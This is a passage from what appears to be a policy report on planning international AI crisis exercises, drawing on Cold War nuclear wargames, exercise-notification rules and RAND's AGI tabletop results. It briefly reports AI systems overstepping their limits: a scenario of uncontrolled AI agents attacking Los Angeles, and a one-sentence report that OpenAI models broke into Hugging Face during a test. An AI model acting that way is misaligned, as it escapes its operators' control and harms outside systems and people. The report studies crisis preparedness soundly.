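If the game is played in one language, each of its three turns has about 33 minutes for reading the inject, deciding, negotiating and hearing the umpires' ruling, close to the half-hour turns of Intelligence Rising and the AI 2027 exercise. Consecutive interpretation makes this plan impossible, but using two turns with two-minute statements restores about 31 minutes per turn. Two turns is not unusual. European Values' *Dual Escalation Crisis Simulation* (2026) records a two-turn, four-hour game on Chinese and Russian pressure with 73 confirmed players and observers.

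Simultaneous interpretation, in which the interpreter talks while the speaker does, avoids most of the lost time but needs equipment and more interpreters. Written statements are cheaper if a translator can work on them during the break. Playing online saves little besides travel. In online games of Intelligence Rising, players were more easily distracted by email and tended to be less creative, and facilitators found it harder to follow the game across several video calls and private chats.

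Private meetings between teams also need time, and they are where officials are most likely to get to know one another. With four teams, and two pairs meeting at a time, every team can meet every other in three rounds. At ten minutes a meeting, that takes half an hour, or an hour with consecutive interpretation. The full hour would use up nearly all the free time in the shorter plan. Organisers who mainly want to build contacts would do better to cut a turn than these meetings.

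## Deciding what to announce, with the record of nuclear simulations

How freely delegations talk in those private meetings depends on who will hear about it afterwards. An official can more easily admit that nobody in the ministry knows how to shut down a data centre if the remark will stay secret. But disclosing it lets other governments learn from it, and announcing the exercise tells outsiders that any strange activity they see is only a drill. A sponsor can set separate disclosure rules for the date, the scenario, the players' remarks and the lessons. Governments have faced these choices for decades with nuclear crisis games, and historians can now read some of the files.

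### Schelling's Berlin game

In August 1961, nine days after East Germany began to seal off West Berlin, the Pentagon official Paul Nitze proposed that senior colleagues spend a weekend playing out what might happen next. *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation* (Nitze, 1961) listed possible players from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, including Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser. The economist Thomas Schelling was to help run the game for RAND.

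RAND's social scientists had developed political games of this kind in the 1950s, and, as *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* recounts, universities and the State Department adopted their model. Schelling and two colleagues at MIT and Harvard tried a version on an imaginary Middle Eastern crisis in 1960. Nitze's plan for Berlin followed theirs:

1. A Blue team plays the American government and a Red team the Soviet one, with no more than four people in each.
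2. Both teams write a strategy at the same time. It covers their next moves, what they expect the other side to do, and how they would respond to each possibility.
3. A control team works out where the two strategies would lead and adds events that neither side controls, such as the actions of other countries. It then gives each team a separate intelligence picture, and the teams write again.
4. After four rounds, each team reads everything the other wrote. Red, Blue and control separately judge how the crisis would probably have ended, and then everyone discusses the experience.

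Nitze told the teams to find the best strategy for each side's aims rather than imitate real Soviet or American behaviour. The game therefore explored Moscow's options without predicting which it would choose. A Blue player might have left with a better idea of those options, but any new expectations about Soviet officials would have come from Americans.

The plan was for players to be very open with each other while keeping the game very secret from everyone else. Officials were to call the weekend a "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning", because Nitze feared that the public and other parts of the government would misinterpret it. He also wanted players to agree not to take the game's events too seriously, so that they would feel free to experiment. The risk of misinterpretation is a good argument for secrecy. If a newspaper had learned that Bundy's team had sent tanks towards Berlin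 in the game, Moscow might have mistaken an experiment for a plan.

The Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* records four moves played from 8 to 11 September and also covers a session at Camp David at the end of the month. It is harder to find out what the officials learned. A year later, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon aide John McNaughton remarked that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, repeats the remark as evidence that such games resemble real crises. The remark shows that one official remembered the games during a crisis, but not that they changed what he did.

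The games may also have made a few officials more receptive to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, but there isn't enough evidence to credit the games with it, as some people would like to. Schelling argued for a direct line, but so did Gerard Smith, a senior State Department official, and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor who lobbied both presidential candidates in 1960, before anyone had played the Berlin game. Schelling himself gave some of the credit to *Red Alert*, a novel about an accidental nuclear war. The Cuban crisis probably did more than any game to show the need for a hotline, because Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. No declassified paper seems to trace the decision to a simulation, and Nitze's plan doesn't mention a direct line between Red and Blue.

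### Proud Prophet

Twenty years later, Schelling helped start a much larger game, Proud Prophet. In November 1981 he met Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defense secretary, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He suggested testing America's war plans under the pressure of a crisis, with the two officials making the decisions. The game took a year and a half to prepare, and War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* gives a history of it.

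Play began on 13 June 1983 and ran day and night for twelve days spread over seven weeks. Several hundred people from the armed forces, the CIA, the State Department and elsewhere took part. Schelling directed the control team. Weinberger made Blue's final decisions, but most players didn't know this because a stand-in, Phillip Karber, spoke for him. Weinberger thought people would play differently if they knew he was there. He also feared that the Soviets would learn of the game through a leak at a tense moment.

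In the game, the Soviets attacked the West German capital with a biological agent, and NATO needed four days to work out who had done it. A conventional war followed. When Soviet forces began to break through, Weinberger approved firing a few low-yield nuclear shells. Each side then answered the other with a larger attack. Both explained their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. American and Chinese experts later found much the same with Green-Land and Blue-Land. The game ended in all-out nuclear war, with half a billion dead.

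Proud Prophet is reputed to have changed American policy. Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, wrote that Weinberger and the new chairman, General John Vessey, abandoned several ideas afterwards, including the early use of nuclear weapons. They had assumed that the Soviets would accept a ceasefire after a limited strike, but the Red team retaliated massively. Bracken's account is believable because the two men who made the decisions in the game also held real power over American strategy. But Bracken worked on the game himself, and most of the other details come from Karber, who helped create it. The after-action report that the Pentagon released is too heavily redacted to show the findings.

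Other evidence counts against Bracken's account of what changed in Washington. Five months after Proud Prophet began, NATO rehearsed a limited nuclear strike followed by a larger one, roughly the sequence that had failed in the game. The strategy behind it, flexible response, remained NATO's official doctrine until 1991. Weinberger couldn't rewrite an alliance's doctrine by himself, and planners had probably written the autumn scenario long before, so Bracken may still be right, but the change he describes isn't documented.

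Weinberger therefore got a candid game by keeping it secret, but almost nobody could use the results. The known participants were all American, although the simulated war left much of Western Europe in ruins and its governments had an obvious interest in knowing how limited strikes had turned out. A sponsor who needs this much secrecy should decide before play which findings the allies will receive and who will write them up.

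### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83, the NATO rehearsal that November, is the standard example of an exercise that an adversary might mistake for a real attack. Some historians think it brought the world close to nuclear war, while others think hardly anyone in Moscow noticed.

Able Archer took place in a tense year. In March Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire, and in September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. The United States was about to deploy missiles in Western Europe that could reach Soviet territory. Able Archer was the last part of a series called Autumn Forge, which included real movements of thousands of troops. According to the National Security Archive (2013), a private organisation in Washington that gets government files declassified, 170 flights carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

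Able Archer was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff exchange messages and orders but no troops move. In the scenario, which Miles describes in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, proxy wars spread in the Middle East, and the Soviets invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then West Germany, using chemical weapons. From 7 to 11 November, NATO staff practised requesting permission to use nuclear weapons and passing on the order. A first, limited round of simulated strikes failed to stop the invasion. The after-action report, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Able Archer 83 War Scare* (2013), records that commanders obtained approval for a second round on the afternoon of 10 November and carried it out the next morning.

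NATO held such an exercise every autumn, but parts of this one were new. Staff tried out new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and moved from their permanent war headquarters to an alternate one. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads, according to the National Security Archive's account of a later official review. According to Miles, the National Security Council kept Reagan, his vice president, the Joint Chiefs and NATO's top commander out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

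Soviet air bases in East Germany and Poland became busier in response, and some missile sites raised their alert level. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* (2021) reports American intelligence that one Soviet air army's alert included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then a senior intelligence officer with the US Air Force in Europe, saw the signs and advised against raising the American alert level in return. He worried for years afterwards about what would have happened if it had been raised.

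The case that this was a near miss began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He described telegrams suggesting that Moscow feared a nuclear first strike under cover of the exercise. In 1989, prompted by Perroots, the president's intelligence advisory board reviewed the American files. Its report, finished in February 1990, concluded that Washington might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The board thought Soviet military leaders might have been seriously worried about a real attack, but it couldn't tell how worried they were. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published the board's report after its release and treats the scare as genuine.

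Simon Miles studied the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies and reached the opposite conclusion. East German officers knew much of the script in advance, and they wrote in their overview that the nuclear part served the purposes of the exercise and didn't reflect NATO's real view of the world. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Soviet computer system meant to detect a surprise attack was still in development, and its designers didn't settle its list of 292 warning signs until 1986. The Soviet leadership's next two meetings dealt mostly with domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, who attended them, later said that nobody had brought the exercise to his attention. The Soviet alert also ended on 9 November, just as NATO's scenario turned nuclear, which suggests that the Soviets didn't expect a real nuclear attack.

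Miles is more convincing about the leaders. Nearly all the testimony that they panicked goes back to Gordievsky, and nobody has found the telegrams he described. But the most important Russian archives are still closed, and retired Soviet generals had their own reasons to deny having been afraid. The Perroots papers came out after Miles's article, and a month later he stood by his view in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021).

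The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. An air army in Poland could have loaded weapons while the Politburo discussed the economy. If so, nobody in Moscow was about to start a war, but a matching American alert might have given the local commanders a real alert to react to. Perroots prevented such an alert, and according to Jones and colleagues he acted on instinct, without informed guidance.

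Exercise planners can learn most from why so many people on the Soviet side stayed calm. Much of that calm came from watching similar exercises every autumn, having a spy inside NATO, and listening to the test signal on NATO's nuclear command circuits, rather than from any formal notice. Organisers of an AI exercise can hold it regularly, but they can't rely on the other side having a good spy.

The practice of keeping leaders away is harder to copy in AI exercises, because a crisis agreement needs people who can commit the state. A rival has more reason to worry if it sees the president, the head of the cyber command and three AI executives spend a day in the same building than if it sees forty deputy directors do so. The more authority the players have to make a crisis agreement, the more the organisers need to explain in advance.

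### Giving notice of military exercises

European governments had begun to deal with this problem before Able Archer. In Helsinki in 1975, they promised to give three weeks' notice of large manoeuvres, though in practice this was voluntary. In September 1983, two months before the exercise, they agreed to hold a conference in Stockholm on stricter rules. The war scare therefore can't have been the reason for the talks, though it may have affected the mood of the people in them.

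The Stockholm Document of 1986 required 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and let states send inspectors. The Vienna Document, which replaced it in 1990 and was last revised in 2011, lowered the troop threshold to 9,000. States also send each other a calendar of the coming year's exercises. A state worried by another's unusual military activity can ask for an explanation, and the other should reply within 48 hours. An exercise meant to surprise the troops involved doesn't need advance notice, but the government must report it when it begins.

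These rules apply to exercises above a certain size. Able Archer moved few troops, so by itself it would probably have been too small to qualify, even though its subject was far more alarming than a tank manoeuvre. A separate 1989 agreement came closer to covering such exercises by requiring Washington and Moscow each to give at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers.

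Governments can also give false notice. The Soviet Union used exercises as cover for bringing troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. In February 2022 Ukraine invoked the Vienna Document to ask Russia about the forces on its border, and Russia didn't answer. The procedure couldn't stop the invasion later that month. But when a government has promised to answer routine questions, its refusal to answer one is a warning that others wouldn't otherwise get.

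### What outsiders can learn from the games

Historians did eventually get something from the secret games of the Cold War. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used declassified records to ask why American officials in wargames usually decided against using nuclear weapons. He examined 26 games played between 1958 and 1972, looking for the reasons that players gave in their discussions. Ludvik gives the counts:

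| Reason for holding back | Games in which players gave it |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 12 |
| No military need, or better conventional options | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Not wanting to set a precedent | 1 |

Players could give several reasons in one game, so the rows overlap. Ludvik finds about a quarter of the classifications debatable. In one 1972 game, players said both that nuclear weapons had no real role in a limited action and that using them might lead to escalation, but Pauly counted only the second reason. Pauly's article and its online appendix describe most of the scenarios in only a few words. One is described only as a "Poland crisis", which could refer to some crises where it would be unsurprising for Washington not to use nuclear weapons.

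Still, the count for ethics would probably stay low even if a few games were reclassified. The senior players were also much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s, which is a reason to doubt that students can stand in for ministers.

Ludvik explains that when the government declassifies records like those in Pauly's files, it tends to withhold facts about weapons but release what the players decided and said. An AI exercise could separate its records the same way from the start, with a closed file for information about real capabilities, such as how fast a government can trace a stolen model, and another for the players' reasoning, which could be released much sooner.

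A newer series of games was played with almost no secrecy. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) examined how cyberattacks on nuclear command systems would affect a crisis. They ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams, over twelve sessions at places including the US Naval War College, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 29 per cent of the players weren't American. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State", which had a territorial dispute with an equally strong "Other State". The teams responded to a low-intensity crisis and then a worse one, which together took about three hours.

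The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. Teams in one group could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, those in another knew that the enemy could disable theirs, those in a third had both the capability and the vulnerability, and those in the fourth had neither. Everything else was identical. Each team chose from 16 possible actions and explained its plan in writing, and its members filled in individual surveys.

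No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and 9 per cent did in the second. The rate in the second was 21 per cent among teams with the cyberweapon and no weakness, 11 per cent among those with both, and zero among teams without the cyberweapon. The confident teams struck first, although many theorists had expected the frightened ones to. The weakness led some teams that feared losing control of their weapons to give lower-ranking commanders permission to launch, or to hand the decision to an automated system.

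These percentages rest on few cases, since 9 per cent of 115 teams is about ten. Teams also faced no live opponent, and their choices did not affect later events. This made their answers comparable but left out the exchange of attacks that led to Proud Prophet's outcome. The two results don't really contradict each other, because Schneider and colleagues asked what a cabinet would choose in a given situation, whereas Proud Prophet showed where existing war plans might lead if both sides kept following them.

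The researchers could publish their facilitators' guide because the countries were imaginary and the cyberweapon was simplified, so anyone who doubts the result can run the game again. A government could copy this arrangement for AI by having universities in several countries play an open version of a scenario many times and officials play a closed version once. If the officials did something that almost none of the open teams had done, the organisers would know to ask about it in the debriefing.

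### Leaders who played in public view

Most nuclear games have had players from one country or alliance. The Nuclear Security Summits, which Barack Obama started to keep nuclear material away from terrorists, brought many more governments into the same scenario.

At the summit in The Hague in March 2014, the Dutch hosts had national leaders work through a fictional case of nuclear terrorism. According to press reports, the leaders watched short films about a threatened attack with radioactive material, then chose among set answers on tablets and discussed them. Obama and China's president, Xi Jinping, attended the summit. The session was public knowledge, but what individual leaders said stayed private. There seems to be no public record of how they voted, or of any official later acting differently because of the exercise.

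Apex Gold followed in January 2016 at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Ministers and other senior delegates from 37 countries and four international organisations discussed what they would do, separately and together, in a nuclear crisis caused by terrorists. The American hosts announced the event and its general theme. They used the results to prepare a scenario discussion for leaders at that spring's summit in Washington, which Russia had decided not to attend.

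These sessions show that very senior people from rival countries will take part in a crisis simulation, and that the hosts can announce it publicly. The terrorism scenario helped, because no participant had to play the adversary and no government could reasonably object to rehearsing a response to terrorists. But participants chose from a few set answers on a tablet, which gave them little chance to learn how another government makes decisions. Both sessions were better suited to giving leaders a shared understanding of the danger than to building working contacts between their staff.

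Americans and Russians have also practised together, again on the same side. From 1996 their officers ran command-post exercises on defending troops against a third party's shorter-range missiles. In Vigilant Eagle, which began in 2010, a plane standing in for a hijacked airliner crossed the northern Pacific, and fighters from one country handed it over to fighters from the other. The exercise tested a real procedure with people who might need to use it. It ended when relations broke down over Ukraine in 2014, which made the contacts it had built harder to maintain at a time when they were more valuable.

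There seems to be no public record of American and Soviet or Russian officials playing against each other in a simulated nuclear crisis between their own countries. In the games that taught so much about escalation, Americans nearly always played both Red and Blue.

### What to notify, to whom and when

Military exercises can be measured by the number of troops involved, but an AI exercise may involve only thirty people, and its size is a poor guide to how alarming it looks. Organisers should decide what to announce by asking what an outsider could notice and how a nervous analyst would interpret it.

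If a data centre suddenly goes offline, the shutdown might be a drill, or it might mean that a government has lost control of a model. A burst of simulated attack traffic looks like an attack to anyone who sees only the traffic. A developer that moves its best model to a guarded site could be practising or preparing for a conflict. These actions are the nearest equivalent to aircraft taxiing out with dummy warheads, so they need more advance notice than any discussion does.

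| What outsiders could notice | Whom to tell | When |
|---|---|---|
| Officials meeting to discuss a fictional incident | Participating governments, and the public in a few lines | In a yearly calendar, or when invitations go out |
| Ministers, military commanders or AI executives taking part together | Also any rival government likely to feel threatened | At least 14 days before |
| Shutdowns, simulated attacks or model tests on real systems | Also the operators, and every country whose networks or equipment are involved | 42 days before, then at the start and the end |
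| A surprise drill for duty officers | One senior person in each participating government | Before the drill, with everyone else told as soon as it ends |
| An accident during the exercise, or a real emergency | Everyone who received the earlier notice | At once |

The periods of 14 and 42 days come from the military agreements. Nobody has tested them for AI, and a team reacting to a new model may need shorter ones. The row on accidents is especially important if a drill uses a live model. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking part in a test, so an exercise could cause a real emergency.

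The notice can be short. Norland might send this one to its neighbours and rivals:

> From 9 to 13 March, officials from Norland, Estmark and Vella will rehearse their response to a fictional AI incident. On 11 March, between 10:00 and 11:00 UTC, one data centre in Estmark will go offline. Hospitals and banks will not lose service. No AI model will run outside its developer's test systems. No minister or military commander will take part. The duty officer at Norland's foreign ministry will answer questions at any hour and will confirm when the exercise has ended.

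Each sentence answers a question that a foreign analyst might otherwise get wrong in the middle of the night. None reveals the scenario, the players' names or the legal weakness that Vella hopes to find. A rival can still use the notice to watch the exercise more closely, and criminals might time an attack for the hour when defenders expect strange traffic. The public version should therefore leave out the exact time and place of the shutdown.

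Norland should send the notice even if the rival sends nothing back, because the purpose is to stop the rival from misreading Norland, and that is in Norland's own interest. If the rival later starts to reply, the two governments will have begun a confidence-building measure, and the officials who exchange the notices will have a reason to know each other's names. Governments that already have an incident channel should send their notices through it, because each notice also tests the channel.

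A government planning a real cyberattack could announce it as an exercise, so recipients will believe a notice more readily if they can check part of it. Norland could let a foreign observer watch the data centre go down and come back, or follow the same exercise calendar every year so that any departure stands out. A sudden large exercise during a political crisis will look threatening even if the notice is carefully worded, and postponing the exercise is usually easier than explaining it.

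The public needs less detail but should hear about the exercise early. Organisers can say who is paying, who wrote the scenario and which countries are taking part, since a secret that comes out later invites conspiracy theories like those about the pandemic game Event 201. Players' remarks should stay private, and anything shared outside the exercise should not name them. Organisers should tell participants beforehand which lessons they will publish and by what date, so that participants can speak freely about the rest.

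## Running the exercise and reading the results

Much of the public evidence on how officials would handle an AI emergency comes from a single format, RAND's Day After method. It dates from the early 1990s, when the US Air Force wanted to know how Washington might respond as more countries acquired nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) explains that the researchers rejected a questionnaire because it would have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were. They also rejected a two-sided game because it would have gone differently each time, making the groups hard to compare, and because they would have been too busy running it to watch the players.

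In the Day After game, groups of 6 to 12 people acted as advisers to the president and wrote a memo at each of three stages. The first stage was set on the day of a threatening change, such as a country brandishing a new nuclear weapon, and the second on the day after somebody had used one. For the third, players went back to months or years before the crisis and discussed what the government could have done to prevent it or limit the damage. A blog post, *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009), compares this last stage to a "pre-mortem", in which people imagine that their plan has failed and write down why. People who have just struggled with a crisis tend to have concrete ideas about what was missing.

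### A session, turn by turn

RAND's two-hour exercises on AGI compress this into two turns and require no preparation, so organisers can repeat them with many groups. Ten to 16 people attend, and the story takes place 12 to 18 months in the future. According to RAND, a session goes roughly like this:

1. The players take the parts of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president. They speak for their departments but needn't imitate whoever holds the job now.
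2. The facilitator chairs the meeting as the national security adviser. An expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers questions.
3. The players discuss what the government should try to achieve, go through courses of action that their imaginary staff have prepared, and make a recommendation to the president.
4. The second turn brings new facts. The crisis usually gets worse, though sometimes it just goes in a direction nobody expected.
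5. The players advise the president again, and the facilitator asks what they now think of their first recommendation.
6. In some sessions they also discuss what could have prevented the crisis, as players did in the 1990s.

Several countries could use the same plan in a joint exercise if the players acted as ministers in an emergency meeting chaired by the host country's official. They would probably find it harder to agree on a recommendation than one country's cabinet does, but organisers of a multinational exercise need to hear where governments disagree.

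### How the exercise team can steer the players

In 1995 RAND used the method to study cyberattacks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes the exercise. It appears to be the one whose Iranian cyberattacks Lawson contrasted with those in the actual war. More than 170 people took part in the half-day exercise, which RAND kept revising over several months. Players worked in groups of eight to ten, each under a chairman, and each group's task was to revise a draft memo to the president.

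The organisers also introduced the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a protected core of networks that would keep the country running during an attack. Players struggled to work out what it would consist of, and one comment summed up their reaction: "We don't know what it is, but we must have it." In the June session one team judged it neither feasible nor affordable. The study still recommended that the government look into it. It may have been a good idea, but the exercise can't show that officials would have asked for it without the organisers' suggestion.

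In nearly every group, players also seemed to take the threat more seriously as the session went on. Molander and colleagues say the same thing had happened to them as they studied the subject. Everyone may have been learning, but the scenario itself could also have raised the players' concern. The organisers had deliberately put the most severe cyber threats they could find into one short crisis, and people tend to think an event is more likely once they can picture it. To separate the two effects, the organisers would have needed some groups to spend the same half-day discussing the same facts without the story.

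The exercise team has similar influence in the AGI exercises because it writes the courses of action that the imaginary staff present. In a 1973 paper, Peter deLeon of RAND warned that a scenario's writer can make some options more attractive without noticing. A list of options may also discourage players from inventing their own. If the list for an AI emergency includes a military strike but no call to Beijing, a player has to think of the call and then argue for it against a printed alternative.

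A facilitator also decides whom to call on first, which remarks to follow up and when to move on. The facilitator's summary is easily mistaken for the group's view. This is a particular risk in a multinational exercise, because a delegate working in a second language may not challenge an inaccurate summary. The facilitator can read the summary aloud and ask each delegation to correct it before the next turn. Organisers who plan several runs should also change facilitators between them to check whether one person's groups keep reaching the same conclusion.

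### What the notetaker writes down

In each AGI session a notetaker records the main issues, the capabilities players want and the playbooks they would need, including needs that players only imply. RAND analysts who watched the session then review the notes and compare runs of the same scenario.

These headings make runs easier to compare, but they also affect the results. Two of the three are for things the government may lack, so an exercise will almost certainly produce a list of gaps. The notetaker has no obvious place to record that a group found existing arrangements good enough. Organisers can easily add a heading for arrangements that players relied on and thought adequate.

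It also helps to record what prompted each remark. An invented extract from an exercise on the escaped Tessel model might look like this:

| Time | Speaker | Remark | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:42 | Estmark | Would switch off its machines tonight | The facilitator asked who favoured an early shutdown |
| 10:44 | Vella | Asked Estmark to wait for the judge | Estmark's remark |
| 10:51 | Norland | Offered to send Tessel's engineers to both countries | Nothing, Norland raised it unprompted |

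The last column lets an evaluator see that Estmark was answering a leading question, while Norland made its offer unprompted. Without that column, all three remarks would look like equally good evidence of what the governments would do. One person can't easily keep such a log while following the argument, so a second notetaker is worth the money.

### What American players did about China and about allies

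RAND has published results from several scenarios in its AGI series. It ran Two Moonshots (the scenario about China's $200 billion AGI programme) and Cyber Surprise six times each. The table describes two others.

| Scenario | Runs | Players | The crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 | A cyberattack through vehicles, drones, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that nobody controls |
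| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 | A virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons |

In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, nobody knew who was behind the attack, and players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They couldn't prepare to confront China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess on the first day could have been disastrous.

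Some players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Governments that want to agree on measures before an emergency could start with a list like this, because they can adopt it without first deciding whom to blame.

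By the second turn the players knew that the attackers were AI agents, and all four groups said that cooperation with China would be vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing set up in advance, partly so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. But they also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. No Chinese official took part, and one might have found it odd to be asked for help by a government that was also threatening China. The players also knew for certain that the agents were acting by themselves. In reality, Beijing might have had to rely on Washington's assurance that this was true, and the experts who played Green-Land and Blue-Land concluded that neither side would believe such a claim.

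Players in Two Moonshots disagreed about how to deal with China. According to RAND, those who worried most about falling behind wanted to hinder China's AI programme or speed up the American one. Others thought AI might endanger humanity and were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players' choices also depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who believed the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, faster than the government's usual procedures allow.

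This split matters to any foreign government trying to predict Washington's behaviour. With a different president, or three different people around the table, the same intelligence report could lead to a race or a negotiation. Someone who had watched only one of these sessions might have left with firm expectations that could easily have been wrong.

RAND reports that players in the ten Viral Uplift groups also disagreed about whether AI merely helps people who could already make biological weapons or changes the danger altogether. They were divided over whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them, and over when an attack would justify retaliation. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which makes sense because a health ministry can act on a warning before anyone knows whether AI was involved. These are also among the easier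 things for countries to work on together.

The American players said much less about what they would offer their partners. The groups in Robot Insurgency wanted plans for rapid international cooperation, but RAND's account doesn't describe any terms. In the 1995 exercise, players generally agreed that the United States should consider sharing its cyber defences with key allies, but they proposed no specific policy. The format may be partly responsible, because when everyone at the table works for the same president, nobody asks what help would require or what partners would want in return.

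### The exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

In July 2026 RAND published results from three exercises with European officials. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and based them on that year's *International AI Safety Report*. Germany, the Netherlands and France each had their own session, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers over two turns.

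In the first turn, criminals were using the fictional model FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, a competing open-weight model appeared, and pressure on FlowGPT's developer couldn't remove the new model from criminals' computers.

The ministers had trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis. Governments deal with cyberattacks routinely, and nobody had agreed in advance how many, or how fast, would amount to a national emergency. Participants spent time arguing about this when they could have been responding. They concluded that governments need to set thresholds for an emergency beforehand. Players in Dalian had a similar problem with a different scenario and different organisers, which makes the finding more believable than either exercise would alone.

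A threshold shared by several countries would have to be something each can observe for itself. For example, governments could agree that their duty officers will call one another within an hour if hospitals in two countries lose their computer systems on the same day, whatever the cause. Such a rule would count as a confidence-building measure in quiet times, and in an emergency officials would not have to decide alone whether a call might look like panic.

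Players also had no trustworthy way to test FlowGPT themselves, so they relied on risk assessments that its developer provided voluntarily and might have slanted in its own favour. They wanted governments to have independent experts who could evaluate models, and rules on what developers must report. A government that funds a company or buys its products can already demand information in the contract.

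The scenario made this dependence hard to avoid, and the UK AI Security Institute, which helped develop the exercises, evaluates AI models itself, so it isn't surprising that they ended with a call for more evaluation. The problem is still real, because a company usually knows more about its model than a ministry does. But the three sessions don't show how often a developer would withhold something important, or whether a government's own experts would find it in time.

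State funding also made it harder for ministers to act against the developer, because they had to admit that they had backed the wrong company or supervised it badly, and they risked damaging an asset they had paid for. A multinational exercise could usefully add to this problem by having one country's state-funded developer cause harm in another. The developer's home country would then have a motive to play down the incident, and its neighbours would know that.

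The officials didn't know how exposed their own infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. Some proposed restricting access to the model, while others wanted to simulate attacks on critical systems to find weaknesses. The officials found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a general warning or no warning at all. They also saw the crisis as an opportunity to make lasting improvements, because it brought money and political attention.

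Players debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. Sharing with fewer countries protects secrets, but criminals using a model that anyone can download won't limit their attacks to allied countries. The players wanted international arrangements that governments could activate quickly, because negotiations had been too slow for the crisis.

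That last finding is important to the case for preparing agreements in advance, but the evidence for it is indirect. The players in each room all represented one government, so the delays came from the scenario's timetable or the players' own expectations of diplomacy rather than from a foreign delegation. Senior German, Dutch and French officials presumably have enough experience of European negotiations for their expectations to be some evidence. A joint exercise could test those expectations by giving three real delegations two hours to agree on one measure.

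These were parallel exercises, so participants couldn't make contacts across borders during play. The organisers were probably the only people who met officials in all three countries.

Parallel exercises can still show governments how their partners would behave, but only if the results are reported separately for each country. RAND's summary combines the three sessions, so a French official who reads it can learn what worried all three cabinets but not whether the Dutch would have warned the public before the Germans did. The organisers of a similar series could send each government a one-page comparison of whom each cabinet would have called first, what it would have told them and when. They could then invite the players to discuss the differences in an hour-long video call. This would cost very little and would at least introduce the officials to each other.

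### What a few runs can support

All four groups in Robot Insurgency said that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI. Four runs are too few to conclude that almost any group of American officials would say the same.

Let *p* be the chance that a new group would reach a different conclusion. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* groups in a row all agree is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 53 per cent, most new groups would disagree, but the chance of four matching results would still be 0.47⁴, or about 5 per cent. Researchers who use the common standard of 95 per cent confidence therefore wouldn't rule out a *p* of 53 per cent. After *n* matching results, the highest value they can't rule out is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

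| Runs that all end alike | Chance of a different ending could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

These are upper limits, so the true rates may be lower, and four matching results are still some evidence that a fifth group would agree. But a finding shared by the three European sessions could fail to appear in more than half of future sessions, and six matching runs of Two Moonshots or Cyber Surprise would leave a limit of 39 per cent. To bring the limit down to 5 per cent, an organiser would need 59 matching runs, more than the 52 that Girven counted across all nine of RAND's scenarios.

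The calculation also assumes that somebody named the result before the first run. In practice, analysts read the notes afterwards and look for whatever the groups had in common. Suppose there are 20 subjects, each with an even chance of coming up in any session. On average, 20 × 0.5⁴ = 1.25 of them come up in all four sessions by luck, and 2.5 come up in all three sessions of a shorter series. An organiser can reduce this problem by writing down five predictions before the first run and reporting how each one did.

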